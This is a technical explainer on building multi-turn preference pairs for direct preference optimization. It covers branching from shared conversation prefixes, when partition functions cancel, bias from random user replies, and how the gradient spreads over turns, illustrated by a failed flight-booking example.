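# Building multi-turn preference pairs by branching from shared conversation prefixes

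## Preference pairs, conversations and branches

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a replacement for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses. They then have the language model generate text and adjust the model until its text scores well. DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or text generation during training.

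The original DPO work dealt with single responses. An assistant that books travel or queries a database acts many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and an early mistake may not show until the end. To use DPO on such conversations, developers have to decide how much the two sides of a comparison share, where they diverge, who writes the continuations, and how to pick the winner. Many developers give both sides the same opening and let the continuations differ.

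### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The label may come from a person, from another language model acting as judge, or from a check of the result. Learning from such labels takes an assumption about how quality turns into preference, and DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

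$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

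RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, less a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in most of their experiments.

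They get from this objective to a loss in three steps. The first is to solve it. The optimal model turns out to be the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the partition function, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every response the model could write, so it is infeasible to compute.

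The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is now $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which can be computed from the two models, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that this second term is a value function. It equals the highest achievable expected reward minus the penalty, starting from prompt $x$.

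The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

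Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\ell_\theta(y)$ is its log-ratio for a response $y$. To see the cancellation, suppose a prompt allows only two responses, a question about the user's travel date, with reward 1, and a guess at the date, with reward 0. The reference model asks 20% of the time and guesses 80%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $Z$ is about 2.28 and the optimal model asks 65% of the time. $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.59 for asking and −0.41 for guessing. Both values are below the true reward by 0.41, which is $\beta \log Z$. Subtracting one from the other cancels this term and leaves 1, exactly the difference in reward. A single response doesn't allow this subtraction, so Richemond and colleagues, who train on single rated responses, have to learn the value function separately.

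Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, the margin between the two typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely. The choice of rejected response therefore matters a good deal.

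### Histories, assistant turns and replies

A conversation starts from a history $h_1$, which contains the instructions and the user's opening message. The model produces an assistant turn $a_1$, which may be a message or a tool call. The user, a second model playing the user, or the tool then returns a reply $o_1$. The history, turn and reply form the next history, $h_2 = (h_1, a_1, o_1)$, and the process repeats until the conversation ends. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model solving mathematics problems with a code interpreter this way.

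The model writes only the assistant turns, and the loss should cover only those, partly because the probabilities of user and tool replies cancel in DPO. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the model's probability for each assistant turn and the probability of each user or tool reply. DPO divides this product for the trained model by the same product for the reference model. Given the same history and assistant turn, a reply is equally likely whichever model is in use, so the reply probabilities are the same in both products.

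In code, developers enforce this with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that switches off the loss for every token of a reply. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to database queries, keeps the returned rows in the model's context for later turns to use but gives them no weight in the objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that without the mask, a model learns to predict a search engine's output as if it had chosen that output itself. In a preference pair, the same mistake would train the model to make the words of satisfied users more probable and those of dissatisfied users less probable.

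### A booking that fails at turn 6

A user writes that she needs a flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen for a wedding on Saturday 12 June. At turn 1 the assistant asks how many people are travelling and with what luggage, and she answers that she is alone with one suitcase. At turn 2 it asks about stops and price, and she says she wants a direct flight for under 250 euros. The assistant then has everything it needs except the day of departure. At turn 3 it assumes Friday 11 June instead of asking, and searches for that day with a flight tool, which returns three direct flights. At turn 4 it recommends the cheapest, Friday's 14:10 at 190 euros, and she accepts without noticing the day. At turn 5 it asks for her name and card details, which she supplies. At turn 6 it presents the order for confirmation. She notices the date, replies that she has to be in Copenhagen for a dinner on Thursday evening,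 refuses the order and leaves without a ticket.

Failures like this are fairly common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, giving them the requirements either all at once or spread over a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations, often because a model made an early assumption and then relied on it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight leaving no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant records the opposite, and from then on every flight it can propose is wrong. The user's eventual refusal shows that the proposal was bad, but not which earlier step caused the error. The same is true in the Copenhagen case, where turns 4, 5 and 6 are all reasonable given what came before.

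### Branch points and the extent of a pair

The branch point is the assistant turn at which two continuations of the same history first differ, and a branch is one of those continuations, including the replies. For example, if the assistant goes back to the history before turn 3 and this time asks which day the user wants to leave, turn 3 is the branch point. Common software already handles data structured this way. A function that Hugging Face documents in *Data Utilities* finds the longest run of messages shared by both conversations in a pair, uses it as the prompt, and keeps only the remaining messages as chosen and rejected.

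Developers can also look for branch points in existing conversations. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, first trying to match the task state in each. If that fails, it compares the runs message by message, checking the sender and the first 50 characters. Messages that match this way may still differ after the first 50 characters, so the history before the branch point may be only approximately the same in both runs.

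Separately from where the sides part, a developer chooses how many turns the loss covers. A turn pair covers one assistant turn on each side, and its loss is the DPO loss with the history in place of the prompt. A segment pair covers a run of several turns, and a whole-conversation pair covers every assistant turn on each side. The simplest loss for the longer extents adds up log-ratios, with $C$ and $R$ standing for the turns it covers on the chosen and rejected sides:

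$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t\in C}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)} - \beta\sum_{t\in R}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}\right)$$

Turn pairs are the easiest to obtain. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only on pairs of final assistant messages, according to its *Direct preference optimization* guide. *EngGPT2* (2026) splits a conversation with $n$ assistant messages into $n$ examples, each with the full history up to its turn, so the booking chat would yield six. The multi-turn pairs for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) differ only in the last turn, because a judge comparing longer stretches may find one side better at one turn and worse at the next. *MUSIC* (2025), which builds training data for reward models, argues that such pairs carry little information about what goes wrong across turns.

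### Four pairs from one failed booking

The failed conversation can supply the rejected side of quite different pairs.

| Construction | Shared by both sides | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conversations from scratch | The opening message | A second run in which the user happens to mention Thursday's dinner when asked about luggage; the assistant searches Thursday and books at turn 6 | The failed conversation, turns 1 to 6 |
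| Resample from turn 3 | The opening message, turns 1 and 2, and their replies | The assistant asks for the day, searches Thursday and books at turn 7 | The failed conversation, turns 3 to 6 |
| Expert against failure | The opening message | An expert asks for day, luggage and budget in one message and books at turn 5 | The failed conversation, turns 1 to 6 |
| Search tree | The history at each point where the tree splits | At turn 3, asking for the day; elsewhere, the candidate with the better score | At turn 3, searching Friday; elsewhere, the candidate with the worse score |

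In the pair from scratch, the assistant asked the same question about luggage both times and did better the second time only because it got a more helpful answer. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to sampling from scratch because the higher score may reflect a change in the other party's behaviour, which leaves the model little to learn from. In their method, a judge model, GPT-4o, picks out the erroneous turn in a failed dialogue, and the agent produces five complete dialogues from the history before that turn. The best of them becomes the chosen side if it beats the original. The judge then selects the stretch of the chosen dialogue that earned the higher score, and the method pairs it with an equally long stretch of the failed one. For the booking, that might be turns 3 to 5 on each side.

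The expert construction goes back to *Trial and Error* (2024), which let an agent collect its own failures and paired them with expert solutions to the same tasks. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is closest to the booking case, but it constructed both sides of each pair instead of collecting a model's own failures. When a request lacks a detail that a tool needs, the assistant in the chosen conversation asks for it. In the rejected conversation, the assistant skips some or all of the questions and calls the tool with invented values. The two conversations share only the user's first message, and the loss masks all user turns. Because asking takes extra turns, the chosen conversation in these pairs is always longer, averaging 4.1 turns against 2.8 for the rejected one.

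A search tree produces many pairs at once. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a coaching dialogue does not branch until a selected turn, where the coach model samples several candidate utterances from the same history. Each candidate starts a branch that later splits again, and the method compares candidates that share a history. In a tree that starts at turn 3 of the booking, the candidates might be asking for the day, searching Friday, and searching Thursday on a guess. The lucky guess leads to a ticket, as asking does, so a label based only on the outcome would count the guess as good.

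Each of these constructions raises two questions: which turns does it train, and does the partition function still cancel? Pairing the whole expert conversation against the whole failed one pushes down the probability of all six turns of the failed chat, including the sensible question about luggage. The resampled pair doesn't train turns 1 and 2, even if the loss covers the whole conversation, because identical turns after identical histories have identical log-ratios, which subtract to zero. If the resampled pair is cut down to a single turn, it teaches the model to ask for the day but not how to use the answer.

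Both versions of turn 3 follow the same history, so $Z(h_3)$ cancels, as $Z(x)$ did. By turn 4, one history contains a user asking for Thursday and the other contains a list of Friday flights, so each has its own partition function. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, concluded that the single-response derivation fails at this point, while Xiong and colleagues showed that the summed loss still holds if the replies are deterministic.

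## When the partition function cancels in a conversation

Shi and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both start from the fact that each conversation history has its own partition function. Shi and colleagues hold that DPO's derivation therefore fails in multi-turn conversations. In the derivation by Xiong and colleagues, however, every partition function except the first cancels, and the first cancels when the two sides of a pair are compared, because they share it. The derivation still leaves a term for how much better or worse than expected the replies to the model turned out, and in conversations with people this term is the obstacle, rather than the partition functions.

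### The argument that it cannot cancel

The case for failure runs as follows.

1. In any history $h$, the optimal model takes turn $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\exp(r(h,a)/\beta)/Z(h)$, where $r(h,a)$ is the reward for that turn.
2. The partition function $Z(h)$ differs from history to history.
3. After the branch point, the two sides of a pair pass through different histories.
4. Rewriting the reward of each turn as $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(h)$ therefore puts different partition functions on the two sides, and subtraction doesn't remove them.

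Partition functions do differ between histories, and the two sides of a pair do pass through different histories. The mistake is in the formula for the optimal model, which holds only for the last turn. Any earlier turn also affects what can happen later, so its exponent must contain the turn's value, $Q(h,a)$, which counts everything expected to follow from it.

In the Copenhagen booking, the reward comes only at the end of the conversation, so $r$ is zero for anything the assistant might do at turn 3. With $r$ in the exponent, the "optimal" model at turn 3 is therefore the reference model, and it guesses the day just as often. Replacing $r$ with $Q$ makes asking for the day more probable, because asking leads to a ticket more often than guessing does.

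Shi and colleagues responded by changing the penalty so that the same constant applies to all histories, and Kong, Ma and colleagues adopted this change for dialogue in *SDPO*. The ordinary penalty works without this change if the exponent is right.

### Working backwards and adding up

Xiong and colleagues look for the model with the best expected outcome, less a penalty at every turn:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[u(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big]\Big]$$

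Here $\tau$ is a complete conversation with $T$ assistant turns and $u(\tau)$ is its outcome, for example 1 if the user gets her ticket and 0 if she doesn't. The expectation is over both the model's turns and the replies to them.

They solve this from the end. After the last turn nothing is left to happen, so the value of that turn is the outcome itself. The value of any earlier turn is the value of the next history, averaged over the replies that might come back:

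$$Q(h_T,a_T) = u(\tau), \qquad Q(h_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(h_{t+1})\big] \;\text{ for } t<T$$

The value of a history comes from the values of the turns available in it:

$$V(h_t) = \beta \log Z(h_t), \qquad Z(h_t) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}Q(h_t,a)\Big)$$

Each history now poses the same problem as a single prompt, with $Q$ in place of the reward, and the solution has the familiar form:

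$$\pi^*(a\mid h_t) = \frac{1}{Z(h_t)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}Q(h_t,a)\Big)$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta\,\ell^*_t = Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)$, where $\ell^*_t$ is the optimal model's log-ratio for turn $t$. At every turn but the last, $Q$ is an average over possible next histories, whereas the conversation continues from one of them. The difference is the surprise in the reply:

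$$\varepsilon_t = V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(h_{t+1})\big]$$

Substituting this in gives $\beta\,\ell^*_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t) - \varepsilon_t$ before the last turn and $\beta\,\ell^*_T = u(\tau) - V(h_T)$ at the last turn. In the sum over all turns, each of $V(h_2), \dots, V(h_T)$ appears once with a plus sign, as the history a turn leads to, and once with a minus sign, as the history the next turn starts from. They cancel, which leaves

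$$u(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell^*_t \;+\; V(h_1) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t$$

The paper's published derivation contains two errors. Two intermediate equations omit the factor $\beta$ in front of the log-ratio, though the summed equation includes it, and the final loss swaps the chosen and rejected sides.

The intermediate partition functions therefore cancel within each side's sum. The only such term left is $V(h_1)$, and subtracting one side from the other removes it if both start from the same history. The sides may differ in length because each sum telescopes separately.

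In a small version of the booking example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model at turn 3 asks for the day or guesses it with equal probability. After asking, it completes the booking (outcome 2) or gives up (outcome 0) with equal probability. After guessing, it always fails (outcome 0). Working backwards from the outcomes gives a partition function of 4.19 after asking, 1 after guessing and 2.60 at turn 3. The optimal model's log-ratio is 0.48 for asking and 0.57 for then completing the booking, a total of 1.05. The log-ratio is −0.95 for guessing and zero for each forced turn that follows. The totals for the completed booking and the failed guess differ by 2.00, exactly the difference in outcome, even though the partition functions after asking and after guessing are quite different.

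In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had found the same cancellation for tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes one at a time. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The value of the prompt cancels when both responses start from it, even if they differ in length. This result is also a check on the argument of Shi and colleagues. A single response is a series of choices, each made after a different text and each with its own partition function. If different partition functions were enough to make DPO fail, it would fail for single responses too.

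### When replies are predictable

If the history and the assistant turn determine the user's reply, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The summed log-ratios of two complete conversations then differ by exactly the difference in outcome, and the optimal model minimizes the loss. DPO's usual assumptions are still needed: labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model on outcomes, enough varied data, and a model flexible enough to fit them. The conversations must also be complete, because a loss that stops early leaves the value of the last history reached on each side, and these values generally differ.

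Xiong and colleagues work in this setting, since running the same code normally gives the same output. In 2024, they raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.5% to 83.9% with several rounds of training on conversations labeled only by their final answers.

Few other environments are so predictable. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reserve restaurant tables on a live website, and they point out that it can't know which tables are free before it looks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) defines an environment as stochastic if even one action in one state can lead to more than one next state. DPO requires somewhat less than full determinism, because only replies that change the value of the history cause trouble. A flight search that may or may not find a free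 seat is a problem, but a user who might write either "Thursday" or "on Thursday, please" is not.

### When replies are random

The sum of the $\varepsilon_t$ is the reply-noise term. Xiong and colleagues state a bound on it. With probability at least 0.9,

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t\Big| \;\le\; 4\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the next history's value, given the current history and turn. If nine replies each shift the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1.2. Where failure counts 0 and success 1, noise of that size could hide the entire difference between them, although a typical total would be nearer 0.3.

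The noise doesn't average out over a large dataset, even though each surprise has mean zero, because the labels depend on the outcomes through the sigmoid $\sigma$, and the average of a sigmoid is not the sigmoid of the average. Xiong and colleagues say that in chats with a person, or with another model playing the user, their loss is biased and can't lead to the optimal model.

An example with two opening turns, A and B, shows roughly how large the bias is. Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the reference model choose each opening half the time. After A, the reply leads to an outcome of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to 0. After B, the outcome is always 1. The closing turn is forced. Both openings have a value of 1, so the optimal model chooses each half the time, as the reference model does.

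Now train on whole-conversation pairs in which one side opens with A and the other with B, with Bradley-Terry labels based on the outcomes. In a tenth of the pairs the outcomes are 10 and 1, and A's side wins with probability $\sigma(9)$, which is almost 1. In the others they are 0 and 1, and A's side wins with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27. Overall,

$$p(\text{A preferred}) = 0.1\,\sigma(9) + 0.9\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.34$$

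The forced closing turn has a log-ratio of zero, so the model can fit this frequency only through its opening turn. With equal reference probabilities, the probability that DPO assigns to A winning is $\sigma(\log\pi(A) - \log\pi(B))$, which equals $\pi(A)$. The trained model therefore picks A 34% of the time instead of 50%. More data would make the 34% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

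The sigmoid flattens large differences. A margin of 9 gives A's side little more chance of winning than a margin of 4 would, so the size of the rare large outcome, which makes A as good as B, barely affects A's win rate. The sigmoid also gives too little weight to rare disasters. Suppose A led to an outcome of 2 nine times in ten and to −8 otherwise. Its value would again be 1, but A's side would win 66% of the comparisons and the trained model would choose A 66% of the time.

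Developers often label the side with the better outcome as the winner every time, without the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the original example, A's side then wins only 10% of the pairs, and the model's probability of choosing A falls to 10%.

### Treating the conversation as one response

There is a shortcut that seems to avoid all this. One could regard the complete conversation as a single response to the opening message, put its probability into the ordinary DPO loss, and let the reply probabilities cancel. Xiong and colleagues consider this and arrive at a formula identical to their own. The formula doesn't reveal the problem, but the optimum it presupposes does:

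$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{\tilde Z(h_1)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}u(\tau)\Big)$$

The probability $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ includes the user's replies, and $\tilde Z(h_1)$ sums over whole conversations, so raising the probability of good conversations means raising the probability of good user replies as well as good assistant turns. In the A/B example, conversations that open with A would make up 99.9% of the total, and the lucky reply would follow A more than 99.9% of the time, up from 10%. The assistant can't bring this about because it controls only its own turns.

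Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, analysed this problem for sequential decisions in general. Reweighting whole trajectories replaces the average over next states with

$$\tilde Q(h_t,a_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\tilde V(h_{t+1})\Big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde V$ is the value of a history under the same reweighting. One very good possibility can dominate this expression even when it is improbable. For turn A it comes to 7.7 instead of 1. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking: the agent behaves as if it had some control over its surroundings. His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the agent's own choices change, which brings back the plain average that Xiong and colleagues use. With deterministic replies there is nothing to reweight, and both calculations give the same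 answer.

The trained model in the A/B example ends up at 34% because the loss contains only the log-ratios of the assistant turns. These can't represent a change in the replies, so training produces the closest fit to the observed wins. The model therefore can't reach the 99.9% optimum that the shortcut describes, and its 34% also differs from the correct 50%.

### Labeling a single turn by its value

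Random replies do no harm if the label compares the values of two turns instead of the outcomes of two conversations. Both turns follow the same history, so $V(h_t)$ cancels directly:

$$Q(h_t,a^w) - Q(h_t,a^l) = \beta\,\big[\,\ell^*(a^w) - \ell^*(a^l)\,\big]$$

The averaging over replies happens inside $Q$, before the sigmoid is applied. The difference in $Q$ between A and B is zero, each wins half the comparisons, and the model stays at 50%.

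*Agent Q* states this as Theorem 1. The theorem assumes that the reference model generated the histories and that, in each history, the probability of preferring one turn to another is $\sigma(Q(h_t,a^w) - Q(h_t,a^l))$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss on these turn pairs is then the optimal one, $\pi^*(a\mid h_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\exp(Q(h_t,a)/\beta)$. For the ordinary objective, with a penalty on each turn, this is an exception to Shi and colleagues' earlier claim that no loss can rigorously optimize the reinforcement learning objective in dynamic environments.

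However, this has demanding data requirements. $Q$ must be the value under optimal play from the next turn on, which nobody knows at the start of training. The pairs must cover the histories and turns that matter. The history must also contain everything relevant to what happens next, but the agent that Putta and colleagues built keeps its past actions and the current web page, not the earlier pages.

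The labels also have to be noisy in the right way. If $Q$ is a probability of success, a turn certain to succeed should beat a turn certain to fail in only 73% of comparisons, since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. Putta and colleagues instead keep the pairs whose estimated values differ by more than a threshold and always label the higher-valued turn as preferred. With labels that never vary, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so the minimum described by the theorem no longer exists and training has to stop at some finite gap. Their value estimate mixes average success in a tree search with a language model's ranking of the options.

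Putta and colleagues base their proof on a theorem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), which concerns the steps of a mathematical solution. The model receives no outside response between those steps, so the setting is deterministic. The theorem also defines value differently, as the chance of reaching the right answer if a chosen model writes the rest. That model could be, for instance, the best of five attempts by the model before preference training. DPO on suitably sampled step pairs then gives the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which trains more heavily on steps that improve that chance. The improvement is measured against the chosen model's continuations, not optimal ones. If that model usually gets a booking wrong even after asking for the right day, asking will seem less valuable than it could be.

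Developers can estimate such values by averaging several rollouts of each turn. In the A/B example, averaging ten rollouts per side before applying the sigmoid raises A's share of wins from 34% to 49%.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, need only one rollout per side, because they use a different loss. They pick a turn at random in a conversation written by the current model, sample two versions of that turn, and let the model finish both conversations. They then fit the scaled difference in log-ratios to the difference in the final scores:

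$$\Big(\beta\,\big[\,\ell_\theta(a_t) - \ell_\theta(a_t')\,\big] - \big[\,u(\tau) - u(\tau')\,\big]\Big)^2$$

The best prediction under squared error is the average, so lucky and unlucky replies offset each other over the dataset. For A and B, this loss gives 50% from the same rollouts that gave 34% with DPO. However, it needs a numerical score for each conversation, while DPO needs only a label for which one was better.

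In each round, this method uses the current model as the reference model, and $Q$ is the value of a turn if the current model continues the conversation. Gao and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the models performs nearly as well as any other model whose histories and turns the training data cover. The gap depends on the number of rounds, the length of the conversation, the coverage and the average error of the fit. Their proof allows for random replies.

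### What a shared prefix guarantees

Suppose two conversations are the same up to the branch point at turn $b$. Their earlier turns have the same log-ratios, and their earlier replies contain the same surprises. Subtracting one side from the other leaves

$$u(\tau^w) - u(\tau^l) = \beta\Big(\sum_{t\ge b}\ell^{*w}_t - \sum_{t\ge b}\ell^{*l}_t\Big) + \Big(\sum_{t\ge b}\varepsilon^w_t - \sum_{t\ge b}\varepsilon^l_t\Big)$$

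where the sums of surprises end with the last reply on each side. A longer shared prefix therefore removes the reply noise that arose before the branch point and none of the noise that arises after it. It isn't needed for the partition functions, since a shared opening message already takes care of those.

In the pair of bookings made from scratch, the lucky answer about luggage raises the value of one history at turn 2. Branching at turn 3 gives both sides the same answer about luggage, which removes that luck from the comparison. If the assistant then asks for the day and finds that Thursday's flights are full, that bad luck still counts against asking. The A/B pair also has an identical history up to its branch point, but it still produces 34%.

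At the other extreme, the two sides can share everything up to the final turn. No reply follows that turn, so no noise is left, but the pair then trains only the final turn.

The guarantee also requires the histories to be identical. Approximate matching can pair a history in which the user has named a day with one in which she hasn't. If the loss starts at the branch point, the difference in value between the two histories stays in the comparison and looks like a difference between the turns.

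### Correcting the labels or the loss

One can ask the judge to disregard luck instead of averaging outcomes. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by regret, the value that each decision gave up relative to optimal behaviour. In the terms used here, a conversation's regret is the sum of $V(h_t) - Q(h_t,a_t)$ over its turns. This exactly equals minus $\beta$ times the summed log-ratios of the optimal model, with no surprise term. The paper proves that with unlimited preferences of this kind, the method finds the optimal model whether or not the environment is random. The basic version has no reference model, but the paper notes that the method can be extended to include one.

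A judge of this sort would be indifferent between A and B however the conversation turned out. A person reading a transcript can apply that standard naturally, but it is difficult to apply with an automatic check that only tests whether the ticket exists. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats the standard as one that designers can influence. Besides regret, it analyses partial return (the reward collected) and change in expected return, which also includes the change in expected future reward. If both use the optimal value function, regret and change in expected return rank conversations identically when replies are deterministic and differ by the noise term when replies are random.

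Xiong and colleagues suggest leaving the labels alone and correcting the loss. A second network would learn the values of histories, and sampled replies would then provide an estimate $\hat N$ of the noise on each side, which enters the loss as a margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t \ell^w_t - \beta\sum_t \ell^l_t + \hat N^w - \hat N^l\Big)$$

For the A/B pair, the noise on A's side is 9 after the lucky reply and −1 otherwise, and the noise on B's side is zero. With these margins, the loss is lowest at 50%. Xiong and colleagues left the method to future work and said it would blur the distinction between direct preference learning and conventional reinforcement learning. Much of DPO's appeal is that it needs no value network.

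Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly corrected related errors. *SPPD* (2025), the closest in form, trains on pairs of reasoning steps and adds a margin based on the values of the states that the two steps lead to. It estimates these values with a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. Ordinary step-level DPO ends the comparison after one step, which in effect sets these values to zero, and the margin corrects for this. There is no reply noise to correct, because no outside reply comes between the steps.

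*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) addresses the problem of mistaking bad play for bad luck. Suppose the assistant asks for the right day and a weak model then mishandles the rest of the booking. A method that assumes optimal play throughout will attribute the failure to the environment. The paper proposes recording which model produced each stretch of behaviour and including that model's departure from optimal play in the regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It splits regret into a part that coincides with the DPO objective and a part that penalizes the gap between the data's author and the optimal model over the rest of the rollout. Both corrections matter for pairs written by experts or older models, but neither removes the effect of luck in the replies that arrive while the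 optimal model is playing.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) derives bias and variance bounds for losses over whole trajectories, single steps and groups of steps. In its analysis, the group loss is biased because it cuts off later rewards, which the whole-trajectory loss includes. The loss on the A/B conversations is biased even though they are complete, so avoiding truncation isn't enough to remove bias when replies are random.

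The most recent approach returns to branching. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) collects sets of branches from matching states, labels them by whether their rollouts succeed, and trains the model towards target odds among the successful branches, with those odds set relative to the reference model. Because the branches start from the same state, luck before the split doesn't affect the comparison. The only supervision is still success or failure at the end, so a branch that succeeded because of a lucky reply counts as a success unless further rollouts of the same turn show otherwise.

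## Which turns receive the learning signal

Even a correct label applies to a whole side of a pair, and often only one turn on the losing side was bad. The gradient of the loss shows how training spreads the label over the turns.

### The gradient of a pair that parts at turn b

Let $\Delta$ be the summed log-ratio of the chosen side minus that of the rejected side, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The shared turns before the branch point $b$ cancel in $\Delta$, and the frozen reference model has no gradient. This leaves

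$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Big[\sum_{t\ge b}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)\;-\;\sum_{t\ge b}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)\Big]$$

where each sum runs to the end of its own side. The factor in front of the bracket is a single number for the whole pair. It starts at $\beta/2$, when the trained model still equals the reference model, and has fallen to about a tenth of that by the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3. Each training step pushes up every chosen turn from $b$ onwards and pushes down every rejected one, all with this common weight. A turn that decided the outcome gets the same weight as one that asked for a card number.

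Standard DPO weights every token equally, because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A 200-token explanation therefore adds 200 terms to the gradient, while a 10-token tool call adds 10. Some variants of DPO divide by length, and Shi and colleagues' loss weights turns by their position.

In reinforcement learning methods that score each branch separately, the shared turns don't cancel automatically. *R³L* (2026), which restarts a failed run from the turn where it went wrong, therefore has to mask them explicitly. It justifies the mask on the grounds that both branches behave identically up to that turn, so the shared turns contain no information about which branch is better. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

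The shared history still affects training. The model conditions on it when computing the probability of turn $b$, so the gradient flows back through the internal representation of the history and changes the parameters that produced it. The same parameters determine the probabilities of turns 1 to $b-1$, so those probabilities can drift even though the pair contains no loss on those turns.

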